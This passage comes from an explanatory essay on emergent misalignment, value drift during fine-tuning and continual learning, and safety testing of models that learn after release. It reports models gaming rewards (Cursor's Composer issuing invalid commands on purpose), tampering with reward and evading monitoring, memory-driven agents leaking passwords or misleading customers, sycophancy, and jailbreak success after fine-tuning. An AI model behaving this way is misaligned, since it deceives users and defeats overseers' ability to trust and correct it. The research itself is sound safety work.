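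Before any harmful training, Nadaf identified a set of directions in the model's activity that separated reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions made no difference. But the model no longer learned the narrow bad behaviour either. In this model, at least, learning that behaviour and generalizing from it seem to depend on the same structure.

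### Removing refusals in one area

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar spread without training on harmful answers. They collected refusals from two models with about 7 billion weights each in one area, either cybersecurity or a broader category called safety, and trained each model to make its own refusals less likely. The table gives refusal scores before and after this training, as percentages.

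| Requests | Mistral: before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed | Qwen: before | Cybersecurity refusals removed | Safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 100 | 95 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |
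| Harmless but alarming-sounding | 42 | 45 | 35 | 52 | 47 | 11 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had little effect outside that area, except on how Mistral responded to safety requests. Removing safety refusals affected almost everything, and cybersecurity refusals fell even further than safety refusals did. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the models hadn't simply broken down.

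The last row shows that Qwen also became much less likely to refuse harmless requests, which is an improvement. Training seems to have weakened a general tendency to refuse, some of which was excessive. A model that refuses less is not necessarily malicious, so this change is milder than the one Betley's team found.

Mushtaq and colleagues compared how the original Mistral model represented the different areas. Safety overlapped with all the others, while cybersecurity overlapped mainly with safety, which matches where the refusals were lost. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two interventions. Adding examples of refusals from the affected areas to the training only partly restored the refusals. Mistral's cybersecurity score recovered to 70%, while its bias score reached only 57%.

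### From many values to one

Values could also change because a model reorganizes them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His main human example is utilitarianism, where someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions about promises, fairness and kindness, and comes to care mainly about maximizing welfare. The new value explains many of the old ones and resolves cases where they were unclear, but it contradicts some of them.

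Ngo sees a balance between simplicity and preserving existing values, which he calls conservatism. An AI model that values emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize the two into valuing influence over people. One that values obedience and human morality might instead come to value doing what people would want on reflection. Systematization can therefore improve values, but Ngo thinks it will be hard to predict or detect. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization. An AI that values acquiring resources, and is then trained only where money is the available resource, may end up valuing just money.

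*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* applies the idea to models that learn after release. Such a model might notice that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, decide which takes priority, and store the decision in its weights or memory. Until recently, its reasoning would have disappeared when the conversation ended. According to the essay, several other researchers disagree about what would trigger this kind of change.

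An agent that replaces several values with one may resemble the lumpers in the plant experiment, who generalized well but later applied the new rule to the old plants. The agent may handle new cases better but lose distinctions that the old values made. The two cases differ, though, because the lumpers replaced one rule with another of the same kind, whereas a systematizing agent brings several values under a broader one. The comparison is only an argument, since no experiment described here has shown a language model doing that. Ngo himself expects early advanced AI to be more conservative than people, because large networks have less need to save space by simplifying.

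### Is the danger limited to harmful examples?

One objection is that most businesses don't train models on thousands of insecure programs. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the code answers, or 25% of the health answers, were bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on them did. This finding is less reassuring for deployed models, whose daily work consists largely of instructions and model-written answers.

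Training on acceptable examples can also make a model misaligned. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on advice that was appropriate in context, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. Training on advice to keep and share research data had a similar but smaller effect on questions about app users' privacy.

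The spread was narrow, however, and the models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. The researchers also wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, and rewording them reduced the effect without removing it. Mixing in general safety examples did not reliably help with privacy, even at four times the amount of the training data, but mixing in privacy examples did. A developer can therefore train the model to keep the two contexts separate, but has to know which contexts it will confuse.

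Reward for cheating is a more realistic source of bad lessons. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments in which they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, it launched unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. When there was no clear grader, it remained aligned. It seems to have learned to pursue reward by any means, a lesson that applies to much of what a working model does, but not all of it.

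A company can search its own training environments for such problems. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that the company has much less control over what a model learns on the job, where nobody selects the data with the model's values in mind.

### Small, uneven and often avoidable effects

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and twelve open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. Other groups have produced misalignment in much smaller models by training on bad advice instead of code, so there is no firm size threshold.

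In five of the seven open-model runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Early stopping is a good remedy for a single round of fine-tuning, but a model that keeps learning from the same kind of work has no obvious stopping point, so its developer would have to test for misalignment throughout.

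The effects also differ between behaviours. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on thirteen datasets and tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. A lesson can therefore have broad effects without changing all values together, and it may still be possible to predict which questions it will affect.

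Critics can also argue from Soligo's result that if training can find the narrow solution, learning a narrow task doesn't have to cause broad damage. But a penalty on changes outside the task works only for the topics it covers, and it would also block improvements that a developer might want to spread.

### Good lessons spread too

If values are widely shared, a little good training should improve conduct broadly as well. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours did not fully return to normal. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code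 than the one retrained on secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can leave some misalignment behind. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 0.41% when the prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, which resembled the original training. Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid much more misalignment. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time normally and 22.3% of the time with the code format.

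One possible reason comes from the two-weight learner. Good examples on other topics make it rely on the sign that distinguishes the bad examples, so it learns a narrower lesson. Its answers to test questions without that sign then look safe.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that good values spread before anything has gone wrong. Researchers at OpenAI gave two models the same reinforcement learning, except that 5% of one model's training consisted of health conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests outside health and significantly worse on one, with an average lead of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. In a test with impossible programming tasks, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with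 14% for the other model.

A control in a related experiment shows that the result depended on the reward as well as the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used conversations from many fields but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on a representative set of tests. When they rewarded the beneficial traits in those conversations, the model improved on most of the tests, but its refusal rate in everyday chats also rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

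The model trained on many fields also resisted later damage better. After further training on bad medical advice, its average score on three broad alignment tests fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for a model that had skipped reinforcement learning entirely. The protection might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the beneficial traits. Still, the result counts against the view that being widely shared only makes values fragile.

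### Forgetting, generalization or both

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) classes emergent misalignment as a form of catastrophic forgetting. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein's models deteriorated more the better aligned they were at the start, as if training had eroded something they already had. But a model that starts with good scores also has more room to decline, and the researchers note that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

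Forgetting alone can't explain the results of the control experiments. Training on secure code also changes the weights, yet it leaves the model's behaviour largely intact. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had none to forget, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after fine-tuning on bad examples. A misaligned model also doesn't simply return to what it was after pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned and pretrained models question by question, the models' scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3. The quick recovery after good training also suggests that the old values were not lost outright.

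Generalization therefore seems to start the process, but researchers disagree about the form it takes. Soligo and colleagues found that different harmful datasets lead to a common internal direction for misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no general direction that carries over from one misaligned model to another, and argues that the effect depends predictably on the training data. If it is right, a developer can't rely on one internal warning sign for every kind of drift.

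*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training both shifts the model towards a darker character and weakens its ability to keep different characters distinct. Good examples could shift the model back towards its usual character, but it might need much more varied training to regain lost distinctions between characters.

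## The case for leaving the weights fixed after release

A model can generalize from bad lessons as well as good ones, and developers have far less control over which lessons it gets once it learns from its users. Some safety researchers therefore want released models to keep their weights fixed and store what they learn as text.

The essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this argument at length, mainly in its third part, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*

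### Lessons that nobody chose

The essay treats learning on the job as an extra stage of training aimed at doing well at whatever job the model has. On this view, the model can be expected to drift towards the kind of agent that scores well at that job. The same thing happens to people. Those paid by the billable hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and those who work in sales often become better at manipulating others.

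A model that keeps learning can become less safe even when most users mean no harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a request, and explain that they need the code for a security test. Most of them are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that complying after an objection usually works out well. After thousands of conversations, it refuses less often, even when someone is lying about a security test.

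Such drift is limited if the updates are bounded, meaning that the model can't move arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. People can see the drift if the updates are legible, meaning that they can read what the model has learned. Updates can be bounded or legible to different degrees, and the choice between text and weights doesn't determine either property. A developer could limit how far the weights may move, and a memory could consist of stored neural activity that nobody can read.

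When a model keeps what it learns in plain-text notes, people can read them, and deleting them brings back the tested model. The Oxford post compares removing a bad lesson from the weights to brain surgery, and says nobody knows how to do it reliably. A developer can restore an older copy of the weights, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

### A sales assistant in two designs

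Consider again a shop's AI assistant that earns a reward for each sale. A customer asks whether a dehumidifier rated for 30 square metres will dry a 60-square-metre cellar. Suppose 60% of customers buy something after a false "yes" and 20% after an honest "no", and the assistant initially gives the false answer 5% of the time.

In one design, nightly training changes the assistant's weights so that it imitates the day's conversations that ended in a sale. A false answer is three times as likely as a true one to end in a sale, so if the training works perfectly, the odds of a false answer triple each night. The assistant answers falsely 14% of the time after one night, 32% after two, 59% after three, and 81% after four. Real updates would probably be smaller, but they would also make false answers more common.

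If a shop's assistant learns to mislead customers through changes to its weights, there is no written rule for anyone to read. The change may also affect what the assistant says about guarantees or delivery dates, because the same weights produce those answers. The developer's testers could notice the change if they thought to ask each new version about unsuitable products. The shop's manager would see sales rise and, some weeks later, returns rise too.

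In the other design, the weights stay fixed and the assistant writes a note after each conversation, such as "Customer worried about cellar size. Told her it would cope. Sale closed." It later condenses several notes into a summary, such as "Reassure customers who worry about capacity", and reads it before similar conversations. Honesty can suffer when the assistant writes the note, because the note records the sale but not the refund a month later, and when it applies the summary to a customer whose cellar really is too big for the product.

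Here the manager can search the notes, find the advice, trace it to the conversations it came from and delete it, without knowing anything about neural networks. But this works only if someone looks and can recognize the problem. The note "Confident answers close more sales" may be true and sounds like ordinary advice, but it could have much the same effect.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

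Safety tests of a continually updated model soon go out of date. Retesting helps, but as the Oxford post points out, a model that also learns from the tests may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. The post suggests limiting how far a model may drift, retesting it automatically if it exceeds those limits, and logging what it has learned.

Stephanie Chan's keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* connects the problem to catastrophic forgetting and to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, where changing one belief can require changing others. If that picture is right, testers can't assume that an update about one subject won't affect others.

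In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) propose testing how a system's behaviour develops over time. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions with simulated users. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning and test each copy, so that the copies don't learn from the tests. The records would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop, and evaluators could use them to train a program to forecast how a released copy's behaviour will change.

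Simulations may not always predict how a system will behave. In some systems, as in the weather, tiny differences grow until prediction fails. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into any of them depending on its experience. Even if a thousand simulated shop assistants all stay honest, an unusual run of customers could make the next one dishonest. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose designs that stay predictable, for example by limiting how much experience a system can accumulate or by rolling back its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

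A system with written memory can also be said to keep learning, even if its weights are fixed. The original tests then stay valid only for the model without its notes. Testers can give the model an artificial memory, but according to the essay series, they would find it hard to imitate months of events that build on each other. Fixed weights therefore make bad learning much easier to repair, but testing only somewhat easier.

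### Notes can change conduct too

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the shop assistant example. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a model read a record of past actions and the feedback on them, then handled a new request. None of the seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business without the record, but with it they did so in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a user who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to try deep breathing.

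The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the result shows that notes can have this effect but not how often real notes would. They also let an agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated customer service conversations and tested it every ten rounds. The agent would have passed a trial that stopped after 50 rounds, because its conduct was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

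In another test, a coding agent summarized strategies from its own work on ordinary software problems over three rounds. When given these summaries, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code. Shao and colleagues then told their agents to treat memories as references, not rules, but this helped only partly.

| | No memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent: requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
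| Coding agent: requests for malicious code that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Sales, service, medicine and finance: unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

Learning in the weights did not look safer. Models that trained on self-generated tasks also lost some of their safety, though gradually. A gradual decline is easier to see coming than a sudden one, but harder to trace to the event that caused it. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show which design drifts more.

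The customer service agent had learned something recognizably wrong, but in *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied memories in which every entry was harmless. They first gave an email assistant the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company that was heading for collapse. The assistant committed more violations over time, such as leaking private information, but so did an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of the emails, they saved the memory at different stages and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the same model gave a safe answer without memory and the unsafe content could be traced to a memory entry.

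Violations still generally rose as the memory grew. In simulated records from a medical practice and a university office, the rate reached about 30 to 50% for systems that searched their whole history, but often stayed between 10 and 20% for a system that relied on recent entries. These rates apply to the chosen requests and don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Systems that retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text, because a summary can merge facts from separate cases. One assistant read that two employees had received £15,000 and £25,000 in severance pay, and promised a third employee £20,000.

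Agents that keep their memory in plain text files, the easiest kind to read, had a similar problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave them tasks in which following their own earlier notes could expose passwords, and added as many as 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. With more of these notes, the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and software, and none of them pointed out the danger.

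Users' preferences can spread in the same way. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored facts about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about costs, and then gave agents unrelated tasks. With all eight models, the agents chose worse settings for their tools, doing so in 38 to 83% of cases, compared with 5 to 12% when the stored facts were neutral.

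These findings weaken the claim that people can keep a model safe by reading its notes. A manager who read the medical practice's memory line by line would have found nothing to delete. The trade-off between generalizing and retaining also seems to reappear outside the weights, since a system that applies its notes widely gets more use out of them but also applies them where they do harm. Text still has an advantage because a note has to be retrieved before it can affect an answer, so software can check it first. Al-Tawaha's check caught 97 to 98% of violations but also raised many false alarms.

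### How a lesson reaches other copies

A company may run thousands of copies of its shop assistant. According to the essay series, copies that do the same job will probably share one memory, because it would be wasteful for each to learn everything separately. Some coding agents already share a file of instructions. With a shared memory, a note that one copy writes could shape every conversation the next day, and shared weight updates would have the same effect.

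Values, like sales tactics, could spread this way. If one copy reorganizes its values and stores the result, other copies will read it. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a small survey for the same series, found that eight of nine safety researchers expected continually learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early agents capable of transforming the economy to drift significantly as a result. The essay also relays safety researcher Alex Mallen's argument that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives a model a reason to shape later copies.

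Text can be riskier than weights in this respect because files are far easier to copy than a whole model. The essay still treats shared memories that people can't read as the greater danger. The case so far is mostly argument, and its main evidence from current systems is that some chatbot characters persuaded users to post prompts that helped others call up the same character.

### What notes may be unable to teach

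The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that written memory can't support open-ended learning of the kind humanity has done since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them, without outside help. He doubts that language models can do this at all, but thinks they would have to update their weights to do it. Models struggle with large amounts of interrelated material unlike anything in their pretraining, and with fixed weights and written memory, they would have to hold centuries of such material in their prompts.

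This objection is serious for a model meant to cure cancer, but not for one that sells dehumidifiers. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that prompts and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom the survey quotes, adds a commercial reason. Developers release better models every few months, so a company that trains its experience into one model's weights must repeat the training for each new model or keep using an older one. If it stores that experience as notes instead, it can give them to the next model.

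Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, compared reinforcement learning with GEPA, a method that leaves the weights fixed. In GEPA, one model tries a task many times while another reads the attempts and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. In two of three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen flawed rewards, so some of the reward that GEPA missed was for misconduct. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026), who introduced the method in *GEPA*, report that it can outperform reinforcement learning, so the size of any gap probably depends on the task.

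One setting rewarded a model for confirming users' delusions, but only if the users tended to trust AI. After reinforcement learning, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned that it was sorting users by trust. GEPA's instructions, by contrast, set out the whole procedure, including how to recognize a trusting user. When the researchers deleted the objectionable parts of the instructions, misconduct fell and the quality they wanted generally rose. Sometimes the remaining text looked harmless but preserved part of the effect. For example, an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still led the model to confirm delusions.

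Others think the benefits of weight updates justify the risks. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that an imperfect agent that still receives rewards after release should never stop learning, because its circumstances keep changing. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) updates a model's weights overnight from the day's interactions with its user. In a simulated four-day test, the gains lasted from one night to the next and carried over to kinds of work the model hadn't trained on.

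If models that keep learning after release turn out to be much more capable, competition could determine whether companies keep weights fixed. The essay series predicts that open-source developers will release models with unbounded updates, which would put pressure on other companies to follow. It also describes an alternative in which a company lets a model learn freely in-house but releases only fixed, tested snapshots.

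### Repeating character training

A compromise would let the weights change but repeat character training, which teaches traits such as honesty and concern for others, before each new version reaches users. The essay series suggests adding a small amount of this training daily to a cycle like that of Cursor's coding model, Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe only learning from users, testing and release, so the character training is the series' own addition.

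Cursor used to discard training examples in which its model Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by issuing invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid commands as failures, but only after discovering the trick. Training in honesty might discourage such tricks before anyone has identified them.

The shop's assistant would learn from the day's sales, then train on examples of honest conduct before returning to customers. Ideally it would keep what it had learned about matching dehumidifiers to cellars and stop giving the false "yes". But where the rewarded answer and the honest one conflict, the assistant is more likely to follow whichever training came last.

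*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested something close to a single round of this cycle, though no experiment described here has run the cycle for months. After several models trained on 60,000 examples from chemistry education, prompts designed to get past their refusals succeeded 20 to 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry kept their success rate at about 2% and prevented most of the decline on tests of values. This agrees with OpenAI's results from mixing in a little training in beneficial traits.

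Safety training may do less when it comes after the learning. When Shao and colleagues briefly gave safety training to one of their self-trained models, the share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. The models and data differ too much to tell whether the timing was responsible, but the proposal would be safer if character training were mixed into the learning as well as added at the end.

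Small losses could also add up. If each day's update left the assistant 0.1% less likely to answer honestly than the day before, comparing consecutive days would probably not detect the change, but after a year the assistant would be about 31% less likely to answer honestly than at release. Developers would therefore have to compare each version with the original release, and stop the updates when the difference passes a limit they set in advance.

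## Which values drift when a model learns a new task

Domingues and colleagues found that harmful training changes some behaviours much more than others, and the same is true of training on harmless tasks. One overall score is therefore not enough for a company that compares each new version of a model with the original release. In small models, about as many of the changes are improvements as losses.

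### Fifteen dispositions after training on maths and code

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) took four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights that had already been through alignment training. They trained each model on mathematics or programming problems, using either SFT on worked solutions or RLVR with GRPO, and tested 15 dispositions before and after the training.

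| Group | Dispositions tested |
|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests; still refusing when a prompt is designed to get past refusals |
| Factuality | Truthfulness; not inventing facts |
| Stability of opinions | Keeping the same opinion when a question is reworded; not simply agreeing with the user |
| Social harm | Avoiding toxic language; avoiding stereotypes |
| Controllability | Accepting correction; describing itself accurately; attitudes to power, survival, short-term reward and cooperation with other AIs |
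| Instructability | Following exact instructions about format and content |

Fifteen scores for each of four models give 60 results, or cells. Elcock and colleagues averaged each cell's change over the two tasks, then used a statistical test to sort the cells into three groups. A cell is equivalent if the change almost certainly lies within 5 percentage points of zero, shifted if the score clearly moved, and indeterminate if the test supports neither conclusion.

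| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Cells shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Cells equivalent | 32 | 47 |
| Cells indeterminate | 10 | 10 |

These averages don't show whether scores rose or fell. Under SFT, 28 cells improved, 30 got worse and two stayed the same, so a single overall score would have shown almost no drift. Changes in individual cells ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. SFT changed controllability and safety most, and the gap between its drift and RLVR's was widest in those two groups and in factuality. All three shifts under RLVR occurred in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, which started with unusual scores on those tests. It became better at resisting manipulative prompts and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it invented more facts.

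The count of improvements and losses depends on which results the researchers consider better. They define corrigibility as accepting correction or shutdown by authorized operators, yet their scoring table lists a lower rate of accepting modification as better. If the analysis followed that table, up to four cells have the wrong sign. The corrected count could range from 24 improvements and 34 losses to 32 improvements and 26 losses, still a fairly even split.

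Different behaviours drifted at different times. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, instruction following had fallen by 7.4 points at the first test during maths training and by 11.8 at the end. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the evidence, increased early on and then partly subsided. Elcock and colleagues doubt that stopping early would prevent most of this drift, because much of it has already happened by the time a model has learned the task. Early stopping worked better against emergent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, where models usually learned the new skill before becoming misaligned.

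### How much of the difference is due to the method

RLVR's smaller effect on values agrees with the earlier results on skills, but the comparison was uneven. SFT used a learning rate four times as high as RLVR's for mathematics and twice as high for programming, and it made more than twice as many updates. RLVR also included a small KL penalty, which plain SFT lacked. The researchers trained each combination of model, method and task only once. *RL's Razor* compared the methods at equal success on the new task, but this study did not.

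The learning rate probably matters. *DataRx* (2026) reports that higher rates generally make a model more accurate on its new task but weaken its safety. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think if developers choose its settings with retention in mind. However, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), whose tests of forgetting included two safety datasets, found that SFT involved a trade-off between retention and performance on the new task.

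Drift depends on the direction of the weight update as well as its size. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), harmless fine-tuning moved a safety measure for Korean by 14.1 points, while two random changes to the weights, each as large as the fine-tuning update in every part of the network, moved it by only 0.3. Applying a quarter of the fine-tuning update still moved the measure by 4 points, so a lower learning rate might reduce drift without removing it.

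Elcock and colleagues tried to limit how much SFT changes a model by adding a penalty of β × KL divergence from the original model. They tested this on two models with 3 billion weights, this time using 112 finer-grained scores.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Average size of change, in points | Scores shifted | Scores equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 |
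| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 |

The weakest penalty hardly helped, and the strongest halved the average drift. RLVR still preserved the original behaviour better than the strongest penalty did. The penalty also reversed some improvements, because it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour whether or not that behaviour was good.

### What changed inside the models

For seven of the dispositions, Elcock and colleagues also looked at the network's internal activity. They gave a model pairs of examples that differed in one respect, such as a choice that gained power and a neutral one, and measured the distance between the average activity for the two kinds. They divided the distance after training by the distance before. A ratio below 1 means the model distinguishes the two kinds less sharply after training.

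SFT reduced this distance for several dispositions, including refusal and power-seeking, but left it fairly stable for stereotypes and for cooperation with other AIs. RLVR mostly preserved it. Across the versions saved during training, changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven dispositions, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.57 for cooperation to 0.95 for power-seeking. The absolute correlation for refusal was 0.81.

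Such measurements could serve as a warning, but some of the correlations were negative, so a developer can't tell from a shrinking distance alone whether behaviour is getting better or worse. The measurements also cast doubt on the partial recoveries, because the model's internal activity kept moving further from where it started even when a test score moved back towards its old value.

A blurred distinction might also help explain why improvements and losses were so evenly balanced. Many of the controllability tests offer two options, A and B, and a model that can no longer tell them apart will choose each about half the time. It will seem to have become worse if it used to choose the power-seeking option 30% of the time, and to have improved if it used to choose it 70% of the time. Elcock and colleagues did not test this explanation.

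They also did not test whether similarity causes drift. Their experiment varied the training method and used only two tasks, which they did not rank by similarity to the test situations.

### Safety examples that resemble the later task

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) mainly varied how similar a model's safety examples were to the data it would learn from later. They trained four models to follow instructions, and mixed in either 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples in which a model refuses a harmful request. These examples were either highly similar to the later data, low in similarity to it, or chosen at random. They measured similarity by the activity that the examples produced in a model without safety training.

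All versions then learned either a broad set of everyday instructions or how to summarize chat conversations. Afterwards, the researchers gave them harmful requests and counted the unsafe answers. The table shows the high-similarity version's rate of unsafe answers minus the low-similarity version's, in percentage points. The first figure in each pair is for 5,000 safety examples and the second is for 1,000.

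| Model | Before the later training | After everyday instructions | After summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.3 / 0.3 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 7.3 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 6.3 / 5.3 | 4.2 / 5.7 | 10.3 / 8.7 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 9.0 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 12.3 | 5.0 / 20.0 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 5.3 / 7.0 | 3.3 / 1.3 | 6.3 / 2.0 |

The high-similarity version did worse in all 16 comparisons, by 6.6 points on average. The paper's headline figure is a gap of up to 10.33 points, although the gap reached 20 points for the smallest model. Hsiung and colleagues also trained the models on harmful data, and the high-similarity version did better in one of those comparisons. In the smaller Llama model with 5,000 safety examples, it gave unsafe answers to 67.0% of requests, compared with 69.7% for the low-similarity version.

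Random examples often didn't fall between highly similar and dissimilar ones, which is hard to explain if similarity is the main cause. After models were trained on everyday instructions, random examples did worse than highly similar ones in five of the eight comparisons. With 1,000 safety examples, the smaller Llama model gave unsafe answers 56.3% of the time after random examples, 48.3% after highly similar ones and 45.3% after dissimilar ones.

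A larger problem is that in three of the four models, the high-similarity version was already less safe before the later training. Subtracting that initial difference reduces the average gap from 6.6 points to about 2.2, and in six of the 16 comparisons the low-similarity version then shows the larger loss of safety. The subtraction is approximate because the paper reports each starting score as an average over versions prepared for four different later tasks. Still, much of the low-similarity versions' advantage seems to come from starting out safer. Safety examples chosen to resemble a single task may cover fewer kinds of harmful request.

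Similarity also mattered less than replay. The smaller Llama model with 5,000 highly similar safety examples gave unsafe answers 39% of the time after learning to summarize. When safety examples made up 3% of the later training data, the rate was 4.3%. For everyday instructions, the same replay reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 44.7% to 27.7%.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) questions whether similarity explains the loss of safety at all. It argues that the damage depends on the task, but that ordinary measures of overlap between datasets predict it poorly. The two papers are easier to reconcile if the damage also depends on the response the task requires, which a measure of similarity alone leaves out.

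### Predicting which questions will be affected

Overlap can also be measured question by question. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activity before harmful training predicts which questions it will later answer badly. They used two Qwen models with 32 billion weights, trained on either risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded the activity that each test question alone produced in the original model. They then used a simple statistical model to try to predict from this activity how harmless the trained model's answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100.

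The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation between questions (an R² of 0.22 to 0.52). In a fairly typical case, their error was about 20 points, compared with about 26 for always guessing the average score. Shuffling the scores 200 times never produced predictions as good, so the result is very unlikely to be chance. Predictions based on activity from the pretrained model, before any safety training, were about as good as those based on activity from the finished one. Much of what makes a question vulnerable may therefore come from how the model learned to represent it during pretraining.

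The statistical model learned from the trained model's scores on some questions to predict its scores on others, so a developer could use it only after carrying out the harmful training and testing the result. It also predicted the final scores rather than how far they fell. Some questions may invite harmful answers from almost any model, and identifying them would count as a success even if training had changed little.

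In a second experiment, which comes closer to the theory, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the original model's activity on each test question overlapped with its activity on the training questions, and then how similarly the two shifted during training. Overlap explained roughly 73 to 84% of the variation in how well the training questions' shifts accounted for a test question's shift in a middle layer, but only 26 to 30% in the last layer. In the middle layer, overlap with random directions explained less than 5%. So new learning carried over more to questions that the model represented similarly to the training questions. But this result concerns internal activity, and the researchers did not show that questions with more overlap also received worse answers.

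### When a model acquires its opinions

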